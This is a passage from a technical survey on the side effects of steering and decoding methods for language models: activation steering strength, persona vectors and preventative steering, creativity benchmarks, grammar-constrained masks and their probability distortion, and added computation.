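The damage from steering depends heavily on its strength. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used steering to make models judge arguments by their logical form. Perplexity changed little at the best strengths, around 0.4 to 0.6, and became clearly worse from 0.8. Accuracy on factual-knowledge tasks fell sharply, while accuracy on formal logic often fell less. This steering is designed to suppress content, so methods that target hallucination may not affect factual accuracy in the same way.

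How a method chooses its steering strength also affects how much the model's performance drops. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared three ways of steering Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty. One stayed within about 3 points of the model's normal MMLU score, while the others lost about 13 and 16 points. The method with the largest loss raised tokens to a target level of honesty. Neutral tokens in this model started below that level, so the method changed harmless text as well.

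Tests of steering against hallucination have often found little general damage. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) steered models to answer questions from a supplied text when it contradicted what they had learned. Accuracy on those questions improved, and most methods had only small effects on MMLU, on GSM8K (a set of arithmetic word problems) and on perplexity. But when the researchers added distracting text, every method significantly lowered accuracy in every model. The steered models had become more likely to use whatever text they received, a change that the general tests could not detect.

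Liu and colleagues' results for scaled-down sublayers and Inference-Time Intervention come from yes/no questions, so they say nothing about fluency.

### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to control traits such as sycophancy and hallucination. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) follows their method. Researchers write pairs of system prompts, one encouraging the model to make things up and one discouraging it, and have the model answer questions under each. A judge model scores the responses for hallucination and coherence, and the researchers filter the response pairs by these scores. They then compute a difference of means from the remaining responses, which gives one hallucination vector per layer.

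Subtracting this vector while the model writes is ordinary steering. The vector comes from prompts that ask the model to make things up, so it may capture that behaviour better than the mistakes a model makes when it lacks a fact.

Preventative steering uses the vector during fine-tuning instead, and in the opposite direction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes the procedure: at one layer, the researchers add the hallucination vector to every token's hidden state throughout training,

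$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

and remove it when training ends. This sounds backwards, but the idea is to leave the training less to change. Suppose flawed training data would move the model's average activation along the hallucination direction from 1 to 4. If the added vector already supplies the extra 3, the weights have little reason to move in that direction. When the researchers remove the vector, the activation should return to about 1. Unlike the other methods discussed here, this one changes the weights that the user receives, but it needs no intervention while the model writes.

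*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) compared preventative steering, steering at inference and fine-tuning without steering in three models. MMLU scores and coherence stayed essentially unchanged, but preventative steering against hallucination lowered the success rate of harmful requests on the HarmBench safety test by 39 to 85 percentage points, a much larger effect than it had on hallucination.

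More refusals of harmful requests are welcome, but the size of the increase shows that the vector affects much more than invented facts. The HarmBench result does not show whether the models also declined more harmless questions. Mahmoud and colleagues, by contrast, found truthfulness methods that made a model refuse less, so developers cannot assume a change in either direction.

Side effects are also hard to predict from the vectors alone. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours changed the others in three open-weight models. Side effects were widespread, and the similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in how strongly the behaviours affected each other. Steering one behaviour could strengthen a second, while steering the second weakened the first. Tests that cover only a few behaviours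 can easily miss such effects.

### Variety and creativity

A method that favours well-supported words might also make a model less inventive. Banerjee and colleagues tested this on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used DoLa and two methods that do not suppress anything, retrieval and chain of verification. In chain of verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the draft.

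Their first benchmark, NeoCoder, has 199 programming problems with growing lists of forbidden techniques. It measures divergent creativity as the share of techniques in the model's program that appear in none of about 30 human solutions. If a program uses a loop, sorting, a lookup table and recursion, and the human solutions use only the first three, it scores 25 per cent. In the second benchmark, CS4, the model writes stories that must satisfy up to 39 requirements, and the team measured their divergent creativity with the repetition score described above.

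The table gives approximate changes relative to each model's normal score.

| Method | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| DoLa | Mostly 0.5 to 2.5% lower | 2 to 3% lower in two models, up to 8% lower in the smallest |
| Chain of verification | 2 to 4% higher in two models, up to 12.5% higher in the smallest | 2 to 8% higher |
| Retrieval | Between 5% lower and 3% higher | Not tested |

Convergent creativity, the ability to produce solutions that work or stories that meet the requirements, hardly changed with any method. DoLa usually reduced variety slightly, but Mistral's score rose by about 3 per cent at one level of the programming test.

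Banerjee and colleagues suggest that early layers contribute to creativity and that DoLa suppresses this contribution by subtracting an early layer's scores. Probes did predict creative programs better from early layers than from late ones. But DoLa also has a plausibility constraint that removes unlikely tokens, which could reduce variety without any subtraction. Banerjee and colleagues set this constraint at 0.1 in their own variant of DoLa, while their normal sampling allowed every token. Testing the constraint alone would separate the two possible causes, as it did for image models.

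The measures also capture creativity only roughly. NeoCoder's divergent score doesn't depend on whether the program works, so a broken program that uses unusual techniques can score well. The story score is higher when the wording varies, even if every story has the same plot.

### Masks and whole sentences

A hard mask also changes the probabilities of the texts it allows, because at each step it keeps any token that can still lead to an allowed ending, however unlikely the model is to write that ending. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can make the model often produce text it would otherwise rarely write.

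Suppose a system allows only two answers, "San Marino" and "Los Angeles". Without that restriction, the model begins with "San" 60 per cent of the time, usually as the start of "San Francisco", and follows it with "Marino" 1 per cent of the time. It begins with "Los" 40 per cent of the time and follows it with "Angeles" 90 per cent of the time.

| Answer | Unmasked probability | Share of allowed answers | Probability with the mask |
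|---|---|---|---|
| "San Marino" | 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.006 | 1.6% | 60% |
| "Los Angeles" | 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.360 | 98.4% | 40% |

The mask allows "San" at the first step because one permitted answer starts that way. At the second step "Marino" is the only choice left, so its probability rises from 1 to 100 per cent. If the system instead generated complete answers and threw away the forbidden ones, "San Marino" would make up only 1.6 per cent of what remained.

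To avoid the distortion, the system would have to weight each token by the chance that the model's continuation will satisfy the rule:

$$q(x_i) \propto p(x_i)\,c(x_i)$$

Here *c* is 0.01 for "San" and 0.90 for "Los", which gives the correct shares. An ordinary mask uses 1 for both. Calculating *c* exactly requires considering every possible continuation, which is not feasible for long texts.

Park and colleagues asked the Mixtral model for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, which it produced about 90 per cent of the time. They then applied a mask that allowed either 00000 or any five-digit string beginning with 1. With the mask, only 30 per cent of the strings ended in 1. About half the time the model began with 0, and the mask then forced it to write 00000.

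Banning a word can cause the same problem in prose. If a system bans "Sydney", the model may still write "The capital is the harbour city of", because the ban doesn't affect the words before "Sydney". The sentence then has no good ending, though different wording earlier could have led to "Canberra".

Park and colleagues' remedy, ASAp, samples repeatedly and records how much of each opening's probability went to forbidden endings. Its estimates of *c* improve with every sample and eventually become exact. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model in advance to estimate *c* from 1,000 unmasked outputs for each grammar. Averaged over the paper's tests, this method's output distribution was four to five times closer to the correct one than a plain mask's, and about ten times closer than ASAp's. This suggests ASAp can do worse than a plain mask when it has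 too few samples.

These corrections restore the relative probabilities the model gave to the allowed texts, so they help only to the extent that those probabilities favor good text. When the rules are reliable, the benefit of a mask can still outweigh the distortion it causes. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), constraints that matched the target helped a 2-billion-parameter model more than a 32-billion-parameter one.

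### Added computation

Jeong and colleagues timed several methods on three image models with about 7 billion parameters each. The table gives the time per token relative to greedy decoding.

| Method | Relative time | Main extra work |
|---|---|---|
| ReWEIGH | 1.01 to 1.02 | Looking up stored image evidence |
| DoLa | 1.10 to 1.25 | Computing logits from earlier layers |
| VCD | 1.98 to 2.03 | A second run with a noisy picture |
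| OPERA | 7.26 to 11.52 | Controlling attention during generation |

Chen and colleagues' attention method took 0.493 seconds per POPE question, compared with 0.537 for VCD. It doesn't compute logits for the noisy run, but still has to process both pictures.

In Özgü and colleagues' tests, repeated sampling took up to 20 times as long as a plain mask, while their trained correction took at most 1.25 times as long.

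A single vector operation needs almost no arithmetic. A model with 7 billion parameters performs roughly 14 billion operations per token, and adding a steering vector of 4,096 numbers at one layer takes 4,096 more. Removing eight directions in 17 layers, as CIPHER does in LLaVA-1.5, takes about 2.3 million operations, less than 0.02 per cent of the total. These methods can still noticeably slow the model if the software is inefficient or the method does other work, as happened with Zhuang and colleagues' correction of the final hidden state.
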